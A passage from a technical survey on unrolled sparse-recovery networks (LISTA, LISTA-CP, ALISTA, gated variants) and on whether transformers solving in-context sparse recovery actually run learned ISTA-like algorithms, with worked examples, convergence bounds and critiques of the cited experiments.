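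ISTA fails the condition on the threshold. In the two-column example, the residual at the true code (1, 0) is zero, so the gradient step leaves the code unchanged, and soft-thresholding then shrinks it to (0.9375, 0).

Ablin and colleagues also reasoned from what a layer must leave unchanged, but they found that the matrix W has to align with A. They considered the Lasso solution, where the residual is not zero, so the choice of W matters. At the true vector, without noise, the residual b − Ax\* is zero, and so is its product with any W. Requiring the layer to leave the true vector unchanged therefore determines the layer's form, a correction computed from the residual, but does not constrain W.

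### Choosing the matrix

In the two-column example, A is square and invertible, so we can use this freedom to set W1 to the inverse of A, with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Weight coupling then makes W2 zero, and we also set the threshold to zero. For the measurement (1, 0), this layer returns the correct code, (1, 0), in one step. ISTA never returns (1, 0), because it converges to (0.9, 0). The layer also finds the correct code for every other noiseless measurement.

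This layer just solves two equations in two unknowns. It works because each row of the inverse is perpendicular to the other coefficient's column. The row (1, −0.75) has inner product 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (0.6, 0.8), so the second coefficient does not affect the estimate of the first. ISTA instead uses the row (1, 0), up to the step size. That row has inner product 0.6 with the second column, so the second coefficient adds an error to the estimate of the first, and ISTA needs several steps to remove it.

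In real problems, A has m rows and a larger number n of columns, so no inverse exists: the product W1A has rank at most m and cannot equal the n by n identity. If the example had a third column (0, 1), a row of W1 that singled out the first coefficient would have to be perpendicular to both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and in two dimensions only the zero vector is.

W replaces the inverse with a compromise, in which each column of W has an inner product of exactly 1 with the matching column of A and inner products as small as possible in magnitude with the others. For the first coefficient, the best choice is (1, −1/3), which has inner products of 1/3 and −1/3 with the other two columns. For the middle column (0.6, 0.8), which lies between its neighbours, no choice brings both inner products below 0.71.

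μ (mu) is the largest absolute value among these unwanted inner products. When W = A, μ is the mutual coherence of A, a standard measure of how much its columns overlap. Chen and colleagues choose the W that minimizes μ, which they can find by linear programming.

### Why the error falls linearly

With such a W, the proof of linear convergence is short. Let the true vector have at most s non-zero coefficients, in a set S, and let the error of an estimate be the sum of the absolute errors of its coefficients. Let E be the largest error the estimate at a given layer can have for any allowed true vector, and let that layer's threshold be μE.

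A coefficient outside S should be zero. If the current estimate has it at zero, the layer's correction to it comes entirely from errors in the other coefficients, each multiplied by a factor of at most μ. The correction is therefore at most μE, and soft-thresholding removes it. Because the network starts from the zero vector, coefficients outside S stay zero at every layer.

A coefficient inside S has its own error corrected in full, because the matching inner product is exactly 1. Two errors remain. The other coefficients in S leak in at most μ times the sum of their errors, and soft-thresholding shifts the result by at most μE. Adding up over the s coefficients in S counts each leaked error s − 1 times, so the leaks contribute at most μ(s − 1)E and the thresholds at most μsE. The error after the layer is therefore at most

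μ(2s − 1) E.

With three non-zero coefficients and μ = 0.1, the factor is 0.5, so every layer at least halves the worst-case error. If no coefficient is larger than 1, the error starts at 3 or less and falls below 0.000003 after 20 layers. The thresholds start at 0.3 and halve along with the error, as the condition that they go to zero requires. If the measurements are noisy, the same argument gives linear convergence down to a floor proportional to the noise.

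The guarantee requires μ(2s − 1) to be below 1, so μ = 0.1 allows at most five non-zero coefficients. Chen and colleagues' experiments used a matrix with 250 rows and 500 columns and true vectors with about 50 non-zero entries. For a matrix of that shape, μ is at least about 0.045 for any W, so the theorem covers at most 11 non-zero entries. For W = A it covers only two, because the largest overlap between columns in a random matrix of this size is typically between 0.25 and 0.3. The networks performed well far outside the conditions of the proof, so the proof can explain how linear convergence is possible but not why it happened in these experiments.

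### What the trained networks did

For those experiments, Chen and colleagues drew the entries of A at random and scaled its columns to length one. They made each entry of the true vector non-zero with probability 10% and drew the non-zero values from a standard normal distribution. All networks had 16 layers, and the test set had 1,000 vectors.

Chen et al. (2018) first trained an ordinary LISTA on noiseless data without imposing the coupling W2 = I − W1A. In the deeper layers, both the threshold and the difference between W2 and I − W1A went towards zero, as the theorem predicts. They then built the coupling into the network, which leaves one matrix per layer and cuts the trainable parameters from about six million to two million. The coupled network, LISTA-CP, matched LISTA's final accuracy, and its intermediate layers were more accurate. Its error fell exponentially with depth without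 noise, but levelled off with noise.

The steady improvement from layer to layer is partly due to the training procedure, which added one layer at a time, trained it, and then retrained the earlier layers with it at reduced learning rates that shrank further with each new layer. The early layers therefore stayed close to the weights that had produced a good estimate before later layers were added. Shlezinger and colleagues distinguish this sequential training from end-to-end training, which scores only the final output. Sequential training pushes each layer to improve on the one before, as each step of an iterative algorithm would. If a network's intermediate outputs look like successive estimates, one therefore has to know how it was trained before treating that as a discovery about the network.

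Chen and colleagues also asked where the gain over ISTA came from. ISTA converges quickly to an inaccurate answer when λ is large, and slowly to a better one when λ is small. A simple rule gets some of the speed and some of the accuracy by starting at λ = 0.2 and halving both λ and a tolerance whenever an iteration changes the estimate by less than that tolerance. LISTA-CP, whose thresholds play the role of such a schedule, still converged much faster than ISTA with this rule. Falling thresholds therefore account for only part of the gain, and the trained matrices account for the rest.

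The advantage over classical methods also held on natural images. These images have no true vectors to train against, so Chen and colleagues trained on a reconstruction error plus an absolute value penalty. They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better. With measurements numbering 20% of the pixels, LISTA reached 28.17 decibels and the classical solver TVAL3 reached 25.37. At 60%, LISTA reached 35.99 and TVAL3 reached 33.16.

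### The price of the threshold

The factor μ(2s − 1) is the sum of μ(s − 1), from leakage between coefficients, and μs, from soft-thresholding. With s = 3 and μ = 0.1, these are 0.2 and 0.3, so the threshold contributes more than half of the bound. The threshold has to be large enough to suppress every wrong coefficient, and it shrinks the right ones by the same amount.

Chen and colleagues reduce this effect with support selection. In each layer, they exempt the largest few percent of entries from shrinkage, assuming that these belong to the true non-zero set. In the proof, each correctly exempted coefficient lowers the factor by μ, so exempting all three coefficients in the example lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2. In their simulations, support selection made the error fall clearly faster from about the tenth layer on, when the largest entries are likely to be the right ones. On the images the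 gain was small, between 0.08 and 0.40 decibels.

Gated LISTA, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2020, takes a different approach to the same problem. *Compressive Sensing and Neural Networks from a Statistical Learning Perspective* (2020) explains that the method was motivated by LISTA's need for high thresholds to produce sparse vectors, which makes its outputs too small. A gain gate enlarges the values to correct this. An overshoot gate then pushes the new estimate further in the direction it has just moved.

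The update formula in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) makes the overshoot easy to compute. If a layer moves a coefficient from z to z′, the gate changes z′ to

z′ + a (z′ − z) / (|z′ − z| + ε),

where a is a trained number and ε is a very small constant. The fraction is close to 1 or −1, so the gate adds about a to a coefficient that has just risen and subtracts about a from one that has just fallen. In the two-column example, the second ISTA step moved the estimate from (0.5625, 0.3125) to (0.656, 0.219). With a = 0.1 the gate would turn this into (0.756, 0.119), which is closer to (1, 0) in both coefficients. FISTA also extends the last move, but in proportion to its length, while this gate adds nearly the same amount however short the move was.

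### ALISTA and how little needs training

If a good W depends only on A, training may not have to find it. ALISTA, which the previous section showed failing on the Lasso cost, computes W from A instead. According to *Hyperparameter Tuning is All You Need for LISTA* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), it uses the W that minimises the sum of the squared entries of WᵀA while keeping its diagonal entries at 1. Training then sets one step size and one threshold per layer.

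The solution to this problem is (AAᵀ)⁻¹A, with each column rescaled so that its inner product with the matching column of A is 1. If A is square and invertible, the transpose of this matrix is the exact inverse of A, so the two-column solution is a special case of ALISTA's matrix. With the third column added, the row for the first coefficient is (1, −0.29), close to the (1, −1/3) that minimises the largest overlap.

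*Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* compared these networks on a random matrix with 256 rows and 512 columns, again with about 10% non-zero entries and a little noise. Every method ran for ten steps. The error is the squared distance to the true vector divided by that vector's squared length, in decibels, so −10 means a ratio of one tenth and −30 means one thousandth.

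| Method | Trained numbers | Median error (decibels) | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTA | 0 | −0.39 | 91% |
| FISTA | 0 | −1.78 | 66% |
| ALISTA | 20 | −33.50 | 0.045% |
| ALISTA with a trained matrix shared by all layers | 131,092 | −36.08 | 0.025% |
| Gated LISTA on top of ALISTA's matrix | 50 | −43.62 | 0.004% |

ISTA makes little progress in ten steps, so the table shows a larger gap than there would be if ISTA ran for longer. The table also leaves out plain LISTA, which reached only −1.98 decibels here. The training procedure penalised the weights to give a guarantee for new problems, and with almost four million weights that penalty became very hard to optimise. LISTA does far better when trained without such a penalty, so the −1.98 figure is weak evidence about the architecture.

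In the table, training the shared matrix instead of computing it as ALISTA does adds 131,072 learned numbers and improves the result by less than 3 decibels. Adding gating to ALISTA takes only 30 more numbers and improves the result by 10 decibels. Most of the gain over ISTA therefore comes from a matrix calculated from A before seeing any data, together with ten well-chosen step sizes and thresholds. "Training replaced the algorithm" would be an odd description of ALISTA, because its designers replaced ISTA's matrix using a formula and training set the step sizes and thresholds.

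### A faster route and a different destination

A network can beat ISTA by converging faster to the Lasso solution or by estimating the true vector instead. FISTA, Oracle-ISTA and SLISTA converge faster to the Lasso solution. The inverse layer in the two-column example estimates the true vector, as do LISTA-CP and ALISTA when trained on true codes.

The claim that LISTA converges linearly while ISTA converges sublinearly compares rates of convergence to different points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the difference when they describe how λ trades speed against accuracy, but it isn't visible in a plot of error against layers, because both curves show distance to the true vector.

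Measuring both the Lasso objective and the distance to the true vector shows whether training has made ISTA faster or changed the solution it approaches. A network that reaches ISTA's final objective value in fewer steps is faster, while one that gets closer to the true vector at a higher objective value is approaching a different solution. Nagahisa and colleagues measured both, using 300 unknowns, 210 measurements and 120 iterations, and showed that learned step sizes can produce either result without changing ISTA's matrix.

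Training on the Lasso cost produced steps that zigzagged around 2.1/L for the first 40 iterations, which was about the largest constant step that usually still converged. Training on true vectors produced large steps for 20 iterations and small ones from then on. The network's threshold is λ times the step size, so the small late steps also mean almost no shrinkage. Plausibly, the large early steps move the estimate towards the true vector, and the small late ones stop ISTA from moving it back to the Lasso solution.

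A network that converges to a different point than ISTA does may still be running a variant of ISTA. Chen and colleagues (2021) restrict W to the form GᵀGA, where G is a square matrix, and show that Wᵀ(Ax − b) is then the gradient of ½‖G(Ax − b)‖². So each layer takes an ISTA step on a modified Lasso problem that replaces A with GA and the measurements b with Gb, which is a form of preconditioning. In the two-column example, G is the inverse of A, so the modified problem has the identity matrix in place of A and a single step solves it. Chen and colleagues found that this restriction hardly increases the overlap between W and A compared with ALISTA's matrix. It also allows training on the modified Lasso cost, which doesn't require the true vectors.

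### Correlated columns and layers with different jobs

All the methods above need columns that don't overlap too much. *Maximal Sparsity with Deep Networks?* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2016) examines what training can do when the columns overlap heavily. It uses iterative hard thresholding, a relative of ISTA. After each gradient step, this algorithm keeps the k largest entries unchanged and sets the rest to zero. It halves the error at each step if every set of 3k columns of A is close enough to perpendicular. When the columns are strongly correlated, this condition fails and the algorithm can settle on the wrong set of non-zero entries.

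Some kinds of correlation are easy to remove. For example, the columns (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, 0, 0.1) point in almost the same direction, with an inner product of 0.99 when scaled to length one. Deleting the first measurement leaves (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), which are perpendicular. A single well-chosen matrix can do this in every layer, but it loses one measurement for each shared direction it removes. Xin and colleagues prove that layers with identical weights can remove a dictionary's correlations in this way if the number of shared directions is small.

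The repair stops working when the columns form many tight clusters, each around its own direction, because removing every cluster's direction could use up all the measurements. For this case, Xin and colleagues construct a network whose layers have different weights and functions. Early layers find which clusters contain a non-zero coefficient, without identifying the column. Later layers then separate the columns within those clusters. The network also keeps a list of coefficients already accepted or ruled out, much like the gates in some recurrent networks. Xin and colleagues prove that the network finds the correct set of non-zero coefficients in finitely many steps, provided the cluster directions and the differences within clusters are each sufficiently spread out.

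The construction proves that such weights exist, but not that training finds them. It is still a serious problem for the layers-as-iterations reading, because the network changes its procedure halfway instead of repeating one step. By design, an early layer estimates the individual coefficients poorly because it is used to find the clusters.

Xin and colleagues moved even further from the source algorithm. They replaced hard thresholding with ReLUs, added the direct connections of residual networks, and trained the network to classify which entries are non-zero instead of predicting their values. Once the non-zero set is known, ordinary least squares gives the values. They also objected to training on the output of an existing solver, as Gregor and LeCun had done, because the solver may pick the wrong entries when the columns are correlated, and the network then learns to reproduce those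 errors quickly. They instead generated the sparse vectors first and computed the measurements from them, so the correct answer was known.

### Schedules that adapt to the input

A trained network normally applies the same thresholds to every input. This is inefficient because, as the proof above shows, each threshold has to cover the worst case, so an easy input gets the same shrinkage as a hard one. *Neurally Augmented ALISTA* (Behrens, Sauder and Jung, 2020) makes the related point that parameters trained to work on average are often poor for an individual vector. It uses a small recurrent network to compute the step sizes and thresholds separately for each input.

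A fixed schedule is also a limitation in theory. According to Chen and colleagues (2021), linear convergence is the best one can expect from ALISTA with one set of parameters for all inputs. Adding momentum, a multiple of the last move, reduces the error by a larger factor per layer, but convergence stays linear. If the error is originally multiplied by 0.9 at each layer, momentum eventually lowers that factor to about 0.68, and reducing the error to one millionth takes 37 layers instead of 132. If each input gets its own best parameters, the factor goes to zero with depth, which makes convergence faster than linear. Chen and colleagues also derive formulas that compute these parameters from the previous layers, leaving only three numbers to tune on data. The resulting network did about as well as the best LISTA variants on data like its training data, and better when the sparsity or the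 size of the non-zero entries changed.

By this point, very little of the network is still trained. It runs a new algorithm that people designed using theory about trained networks, and one could write that algorithm down without mentioning neural networks.

Recent theory has mostly extended the results to more problems. Shlezinger and colleagues review extensions of weight coupling and linear convergence to several measurement vectors at once, and to the Elastic Net, which adds a squared penalty to the Lasso. *Computationally Efficient Sparse Signal Recovery via Linear Sketching and Deep Unfolding* (2026) alternates ordinary ISTA updates with updates that use a compressed version of the problem and need less computation. It proves linear convergence to a neighbourhood of the true vector for suitable parameters. Melnyk and Neumayer still describe the central 2018 result as showing that good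 parameters exist. Shlezinger and colleagues caution that none of these existence results guarantees that ordinary training will find such parameters. For LISTA-CP, experiments suggest that training can find them, at least when done layer by layer on random matrices.

### Target and depth

The arguments for replacement and retention are compatible because they describe layers that must leave different points unchanged. The inverse layer must preserve the true code, while an ISTA layer must preserve the Lasso solution. If we feed the Lasso solution (0.9, 0) to the inverse layer, it returns (1, 0) and raises the Lasso objective from 0.095 to 0.100. If we feed the true code (1, 0) to an ISTA layer, it returns (0.9375, 0). ALISTA is the clearest example among trained networks, since its computed matrix prevents convergence to the Lasso solution but works very well when the target is the true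 vector.

Both theorems describe the limit of many layers, and a short network trained on the Lasso cost can also depart from ISTA. With a threshold of 0.1, the inverse layer returns (0.9, 0) for the measurement (1, 0), which is the exact Lasso solution. It also returns the exact Lasso solution for every noiseless measurement that comes from a single non-zero coefficient. For the measurement (1, 0.03), however, the Lasso solution is still (0.9, 0), but the layer returns (0.8775, 0). More layers of the same kind would not help, because W2 is zero and every layer would return the same answer. A network that has to get arbitrarily close to the Lasso solution on all measurements must eventually use ISTA steps, but a shallow network with a narrow range of inputs can do without them even when its target is the Lasso solution.

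## The view that transformers run a learned sparse solver

The weights of LISTA, LISTA-CP and ALISTA are specific to one measurement matrix, so a new matrix requires more training or at least recomputing the weights. A transformer can instead receive the matrix as part of its input.

This task is called in-context sparse recovery. The prompt lists N examples, each a row of A with its measurement, and ends with a query row whose measurement the network must predict. Each prompt has a new A and a new sparse vector x.

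Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery*, argue that transformers solve this task by running a learned optimisation algorithm. They prove that a K-layer transformer can run K steps of a LISTA-type algorithm they call LISTA-VM (LISTA with varying measurements). They also train transformers and compare the models' errors with those of LISTA-VM and several other solvers.

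### A transformer that runs plain ISTA

An earlier construction gives a baseline. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, wrote down weights with which a transformer approximates the Lasso solution for the examples in its prompt. They cite a finding by Garg and colleagues that trained transformers predict about as well as the Lasso on sparse regression. In the construction, attention computes the gradient of the squared error and the MLP does the soft-thresholding, so one layer runs one ISTA step. Each layer needs at most two attention heads. (A head is one of several attention computations that a layer runs side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values.)

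Since the network runs ISTA, it has the same slow convergence guarantee. Let β be an upper limit on the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA/N, and B/2 an upper limit on the length of the Lasso solution. To bring the Lasso cost within ε of its minimum, the construction needs βB²/ε + 1 layers, rounded up. If β = 2 and the solution is no longer than 1, so that B = 2, a gap of 0.01 takes 801 layers. Twelve layers guarantee a gap of only 0.73, compared with at most 1 for an output of zero.

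Bai and colleagues also prove a better result for randomly drawn problems with noise. A depth that grows only like (1 + d/N)/σ², ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the true vector, is enough to bring the prediction error close to the best any method can achieve. Here d is the number of unknowns and σ² is the variance of the noise. This depth becomes infinite as the noise goes to zero, so the result gives no finite depth for the noiseless problems on which Liu and colleagues test their networks.

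Trained transformers with a dozen layers nevertheless do well on such problems. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformers run an algorithm faster than ISTA.

### Inside a LISTA-VM layer

LISTA-VM needs a particular prompt layout. Every token has four parts: a row of A, a slot for the measurement, a slot for the current estimate of x, and a flag. Each row appears twice, first with the measurement slot empty and then with it filled. For the two-column example, with an arbitrary query row (1, 1), the prompt looks like this:

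| Token | Row | Measurement | Estimate of x | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.6) | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0.6) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0.8) | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 0.8) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 5 (query) | (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 |

The flag distinguishes an empty slot (tokens 1, 3 and 5) from a measurement of zero (token 4). The duplication lets the network train on every prefix of the prompt. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so at token 3 the network must predict the second measurement from the first example alone, and at token 5 it must predict the missing measurement from both examples.

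The attention in this construction replaces softmax with a ReLU and divides by the token's position. Scores therefore cannot be negative, so the construction uses heads in pairs to recover the sign. In the first pair, the query is the token's current estimate, with a minus sign in one head and a plus sign in the other, and the keys are the rows. If u is the inner product of the estimate with a row, the two heads have scores ReLU(−u) and ReLU(u). Their values are M times the row and −M times the row, where M is a trained matrix with one row and one column per unknown. The two outputs add up to −u times M times the row. For tokens with empty slots, a large negative constant, switched on by the flags, makes the ReLU's input negative, so their scores are zero.

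The second pair works the same way with the measurement in place of −u, and adds the measurement times M times the row. Summed over the examples, the four heads give M Aᵀ(b − Ax), which is ISTA's correction multiplied by M. The MLP then soft-thresholds the estimate, and the whole layer computes

x(k+1) = soft-threshold( x(k) + M(k) Aᵀ(b − Ax(k)) / (2n+1) ), with threshold θ(k),

where n is the number of examples before the token and 2n + 1 its position.

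At token 5, the layer starts from the estimate (0.5625, 0.3125) that ISTA reached after one step. The inner products of this estimate with the two rows are 0.75 and 0.25. With M left out, the first pair contributes −0.75 × (1, 0.6) − 0.25 × (0, 0.8) = (−0.75, −0.65), and the second contributes 1 × (1, 0.6) + 0 × (0, 0.8) = (1, 0.6). Their sum is (0.25, −0.05), the same as in the hand-worked ISTA step. If M is 3.125 times the identity, dividing by the position, 5, gives a step size of 1/1.6. With a threshold of 0.0625, the layer then returns (0.656, 0.219), as ISTA does.

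The MLP has to work around the fact that a transformer layer adds to its state. For each entry v of the estimate it adds −ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v), which cancels v, and then ReLU(v − θ) − ReLU(−v − θ), which is the soft-thresholded value. (The paper prints the last term as −ReLU(−v + θ). With that sign the layer would output v − θ for every v, so this looks like a slip, and the construction works once it is corrected.)

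To make a prediction, the network still has to multiply its estimate of x by the query row. A linear read-out cannot do this, because it can only add up entries of the final token. Liu and colleagues prove that if the read-out multiplies the two, the error bound shrinks by a constant factor with each added layer. With a linear read-out, an extra attention layer has to form the inner products from estimates at earlier tokens, which adds an error term that shrinks like 1/√n. In their small trained transformer, the linear read-out was likewise worse on short prompts and about as good on long ones.

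### A matrix computed from the prompt

LISTA-CP multiplies the residual by a matrix Wᵀ that stays fixed after training. LISTA-VM multiplies it by M Aᵀ/(2n+1), where M is fixed and A comes from the prompt, so the correction changes with A. ISTA's correction does too, since it multiplies the residual by (1/L)Aᵀ for whatever A it is given. LISTA lacks this property because training builds A into its weights. Dividing by the position, 2n+1, also lets LISTA-VM use the same weights for prompts of different lengths.

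For a single matrix, M allows as much freedom as LISTA-CP. In the two-column example, setting M/5 to the inverse of AᵀA, which has rows (1.5625, −0.9375) and (−0.9375, 1.5625), makes M Aᵀ/5 the inverse of A. A layer with no threshold then finds the true code in one step.

Suppose the next prompt has (−0.6, 0.8) as its second column, with the measurement (1, 0) and the true code (1, 0) unchanged. The same M now turns an estimate of zero into (2.125, −1.875), because it corrects for a positive overlap between the columns and the overlap is now negative. If both matrices are equally common, the average of AᵀA is the identity, and no fixed M can correct an overlap that changes sign from prompt to prompt. A network that must handle both matrices does better with a multiple of the identity, and LISTA-VM with such an M is ISTA with its own step sizes and thresholds.

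The same holds for the random matrices that Liu and colleagues study, where overlaps are as often negative as positive. The proof of their convergence theorem sets M to a multiple of the identity. They attribute the fast convergence to the learned matrices approximating the inverse Hessian (for the squared error, the inverse of AᵀA), which lets the transformer imitate second-order methods. But the M in the proof approximates only the inverse of the average AᵀA. When all columns have the same variance, that average is a multiple of the identity, so inverting it just gives a step size. The "learning" in the theorem therefore amounts to a good step size and a schedule of thresholds that fall by a constant factor per layer.

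### The convergence guarantee

The theorem assumes noiseless measurements, a limit on the size of the rows and of x, and rows drawn independently from a light-tailed distribution with uncorrelated entries. Let s be the number of non-zero coefficients. There are then weights for which, with high probability, the distance to the true vector after K layers is at most a constant times qᴷ, where

q = 1 − (2/3)γ + γ(2s − 1)√(log(d/δ)/(cn)) + γ√(log(s/δ)/(cn)).

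Here γ is a step size that may be as large as 1.5, δ sets the probability of failure, and c is a constant that depends on the distribution of the rows. The theorem applies once the number of examples n is at least

N₀ = 8(4s − 2)² log(ds/δ)/c.

The proof follows the one for LISTA-CP, and the factor 2s − 1 arises in the same way. LISTA-CP's proof picks a W that has small overlaps with one given A. For LISTA-VM, nobody can choose W in advance, so Liu and colleagues use the fact that the columns of a random matrix become nearly perpendicular as the number of rows grows. As a result, q contains terms that shrink like 1/√n.

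The experiments use s = 3 and d = 20, so with δ = 0.1 the formula gives an N₀ of about 5,100/c. The paper leaves c unspecified, but for rows with standard normal entries it cannot exceed 1/4, because the average of n squared normal numbers fluctuates too much for a larger value. The guarantee therefore starts at more than 20,000 examples, while the experiments use 10. With 20,000 noiseless measurements of 20 unknowns, ordinary least squares recovers x exactly without using its sparsity. For three non-zeros, the theorem covers problems with fewer measurements than unknowns only when there are at least roughly 45,000 unknowns.

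At the smallest n that the theorem allows, with γ = 1, q is about 0.52, so each layer roughly halves the bound and twelve layers reduce it to about 0.0004 of its starting value. This is much faster than ISTA's 1/k rate, so depth need not be an obstacle. However, the theorem does not explain the results on ten measurements, just as the theorem for LISTA-CP did not cover the networks that Chen and colleagues trained in 2018.

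### Twelve layers and ten measurements

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, x has 20 entries, of which 3 are non-zero. The non-zero values, the rows of A and the query row are all drawn from a standard normal distribution, and there is no noise.

They trained two transformers with 12 layers each. The smaller one follows the construction, with four heads, ReLU activations and the token layout above, which gives tokens with 42 entries for 20 unknowns. The other uses the architecture of GPT-2, a standard language model, with eight heads and 256 entries per token. Both were trained on a million batches of 64 fresh prompts. The loss was the squared error of the predicted measurements, so it did not use the true vectors.

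The comparison methods (ISTA, FISTA, LISTA, LISTA-CP, ALISTA and LISTA-VM) also ran for 12 iterations. Liu and colleagues trained LISTA, LISTA-CP and ALISTA on one fixed matrix, with the distance to the true vector as the loss. For LISTA-VM, they used 100 new matrices in every epoch, with 500 sparse vectors for each. They also trained LISTA and LISTA-CP on varying matrices in this way, but left out ALISTA because it would have required solving an optimisation problem for every matrix.

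On new matrices, the GPT-2 network had the lowest error, followed by the small transformer, LISTA-VM, and then FISTA and ISTA. LISTA, LISTA-CP and ALISTA, trained on one matrix, were worst. When the test used the matrix they had trained on, all three performed about as well as the small transformer. The paper gives only some errors as numbers:

| Method | Matrices | Position of the non-zeros | Prediction error |
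|---|---|---|---|
| LISTA, trained on varying matrices | new | any of 20 | about 3 |
| LISTA-CP, trained on varying matrices | new | any of 20 | about 3 |
| LISTA-VM | new | any of 20 | about 0.68 |
| Small transformer | new | any of 20 | below LISTA-VM |
| GPT-2 network | new | any of 20 | below the small transformer |
| LISTA-VM with the possible positions built in | new | first 10 only | about 0.07 |
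| Small transformer | new | first 10 only | comparable to 0.07 |

Assuming these numbers are squared errors like the training loss, a network that always predicts zero has an average error of 3, because x has three non-zero values with variance 1 each. LISTA and LISTA-CP trained on varying matrices thus learned essentially nothing. For LISTA this was unavoidable, since its only input is b. Flipping the sign of a coefficient and of its column leaves b unchanged. If A is unknown, b therefore contains no information about the sign of any coefficient, and the best guess is zero. The result confirms that a solver needs A, but it is not evidence that LISTA's steps are worse than a transformer's.

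The best possible error is zero. A computer could try all 1,140 ways to choose 3 positions out of 20, and with ten noiseless measurements only one choice fits exactly, barring coincidences. LISTA-VM's error of 0.68 leaves 23% of the variance unexplained, so a transformer could do much better by other means.

Liu and colleagues then restricted the non-zeros to the first ten positions, in both training and testing. Both transformers improved a lot, while the other methods hardly changed. When they modified LISTA-VM by hand, setting the columns of A outside the first ten to zero, its error fell almost tenfold to about 0.07, close to that of the small transformer. They had also proved that a transformer can do the same, with weights that ignore the other ten columns. They conclude that transformers can learn structure that the training problems share and use it to converge faster.

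The theorem explains little of this improvement. The restriction replaces d = 20 with 10 inside a logarithm, which lowers N₀ by about 11%, while the error in the experiment fell by a factor of almost ten. A simpler explanation is that once the network ignores ten of the columns, ten measurements determine ten unknowns, so any method that solves linear equations can find x without using sparsity. The improvement is evidence that the transformers learned where the non-zeros can be, but poor evidence that they run a sparse solver.

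### Whether the errors identify the solver

Dutta and Sra (2024), in *Toward generalizable learning of all (linear) first-order methods via memory augmented Transformers*, distinguish two things people mean when they say a transformer learns an algorithm. Expressivity means that suitable weights exist, and trainability means that training leads to weights that make the network behave like the algorithm. The theorems of Liu and colleagues and of Bai and colleagues are about expressivity. They show that a transformer can run such a solver, but a network that can run LISTA-VM can also run many other things, so the theorems don't show that training produces the solver.

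In the restricted experiment, training apparently failed to find good weights that were available to the network. Ordinary LISTA-VM includes the hand-modified version as a special case. If the rows and columns of M beyond the tenth are zero, the estimates of the last ten coefficients stay at zero throughout, and the network behaves as if those columns of A did not exist. Yet Liu and colleagues saw no significant improvement until they removed the columns by hand. If training can miss good weights in a network with 400 numbers in each M, the existence of good weights is a poor guide to what training does in a transformer.

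The comparison of errors also does not show whether the transformer runs the same algorithm as LISTA-VM. The small transformer can represent LISTA-VM, so if both were perfectly trained on the same loss, the transformer would do at least as well. It did better, so it was doing something other than the trained LISTA-VM. It might be running the same algorithm with better constants, since LISTA-VM was evidently not trained to its full potential, or it might be using its many extra weights for a different computation. In Liu and colleagues' definition, four heads on tokens of 42 entries have about 21,000 weights per layer.

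The ranking also poses a problem for the LISTA-VM account, because the construction fits the best-performing network, GPT-2, least well. The proof relies on ReLU attention to produce signed sums, but GPT-2's standard design uses softmax attention. A softmax network might imitate those sums, but someone would have to show how, and then show that the trained weights do it.

In the restricted experiment, the transformer and the modified LISTA-VM had similar errors. This does not show that they run the same algorithm, because any two methods that solve the same problem well will have similarly small errors. For example, elimination, gradient descent and conjugate gradients all give the same answer to a system of ten linear equations. Testing whether the algorithms match requires comparing something that could differ between them, such as their intermediate estimates or how the error falls from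 layer to layer.

The first check would be easy for the small transformer. Its token layout reserves 20 entries for the estimate of x, so one could read those entries after each layer and see whether they approach the true vector, and whether each change is proportional to the residual. Liu and colleagues report no such check. They did try a read-out with parameters fixed as in their proof, which takes the inner product of those 20 entries with the query row, and it worked about as well as a trained one. With that read-out, the entries must hold something like x after the final layer, but the result doesn't show what they hold after the eleven earlier layers.

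### A first layer with a different job

Chen, Zhao and Zou (2024), in *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*, did look inside trained transformers on a similar task, with noisy measurements and 16 unknowns, at most 4 of them non-zero. They set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how much the error rose. No head in the first layer mattered much more than the others, but in each later layer one head mattered far more than the rest.

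They then pruned a trained network, keeping every head in the first layer but only the most important head in each later layer, and trained it a little further. To compare networks layer by layer, they fitted linear probes, which are linear functions that predict the answer from a layer's internal state. The pruned network was almost as accurate as the full one at every layer, and clearly more accurate than a network with a single head per layer. This suggests that the first layer does something different from the rest, though the extra training weakens the evidence slightly, because the remaining heads could have learned to do some of what the removed heads did.

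Chen, Zhao and Zou propose that the first layer prepares the data and the later layers run gradient descent on the result. The preparation estimates how strongly each column of A is related to the measurements by averaging the product of the column's entry and the measurement over the examples. It then multiplies each column j by its average, rⱼ. Columns with non-zero coefficients tend to get large weights, so gradient descent moves their coefficients faster.

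The first example from the two-column problem, the row (1, 0.6) with the measurement 1, is enough to show the effect. Many vectors fit this one equation, and gradient descent from zero finds the shortest, (0.735, 0.441). With the preparation, the weights are r = (1, 0.6), and gradient descent without any soft-thresholding ends at (0.885, 0.191), much closer to the true code (1, 0).

In terms of the original coefficients, this algorithm adds a multiple of R²Aᵀ(b − Ax) at each step, where R is the diagonal matrix of the weights rⱼ. This has the same form as LISTA-VM's correction, with R² in place of M. But R depends on the measurements in the prompt, while M is the same for every prompt. LISTA-VM also soft-thresholds at every layer, which this algorithm never does. The two accounts therefore lead to different predictions about a trained network.

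Chen, Zhao and Zou prove that a transformer with linear attention can run their algorithm. They also prove that, with enough examples, the algorithm's error is proportional to about s/n + ds²/n², compared with d/n for least squares, ridge regression (least squares with a squared penalty) or plain gradient descent. The algorithm's error matches the Lasso's up to logarithmic factors when there are more examples than unknowns, but is larger when there are fewer, as in Liu and colleagues' setting of ten measurements of 20 unknowns.

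To test the idea on trained networks, they took the first layer's output for a set of query rows, ran gradient descent on it with the true measurements, and predicted the measurement of a held-out row. This worked better when the first layer came from a network with four or eight heads than from a single-head network. Gradient descent on the raw data also reached a lower error when they applied the preparation first.

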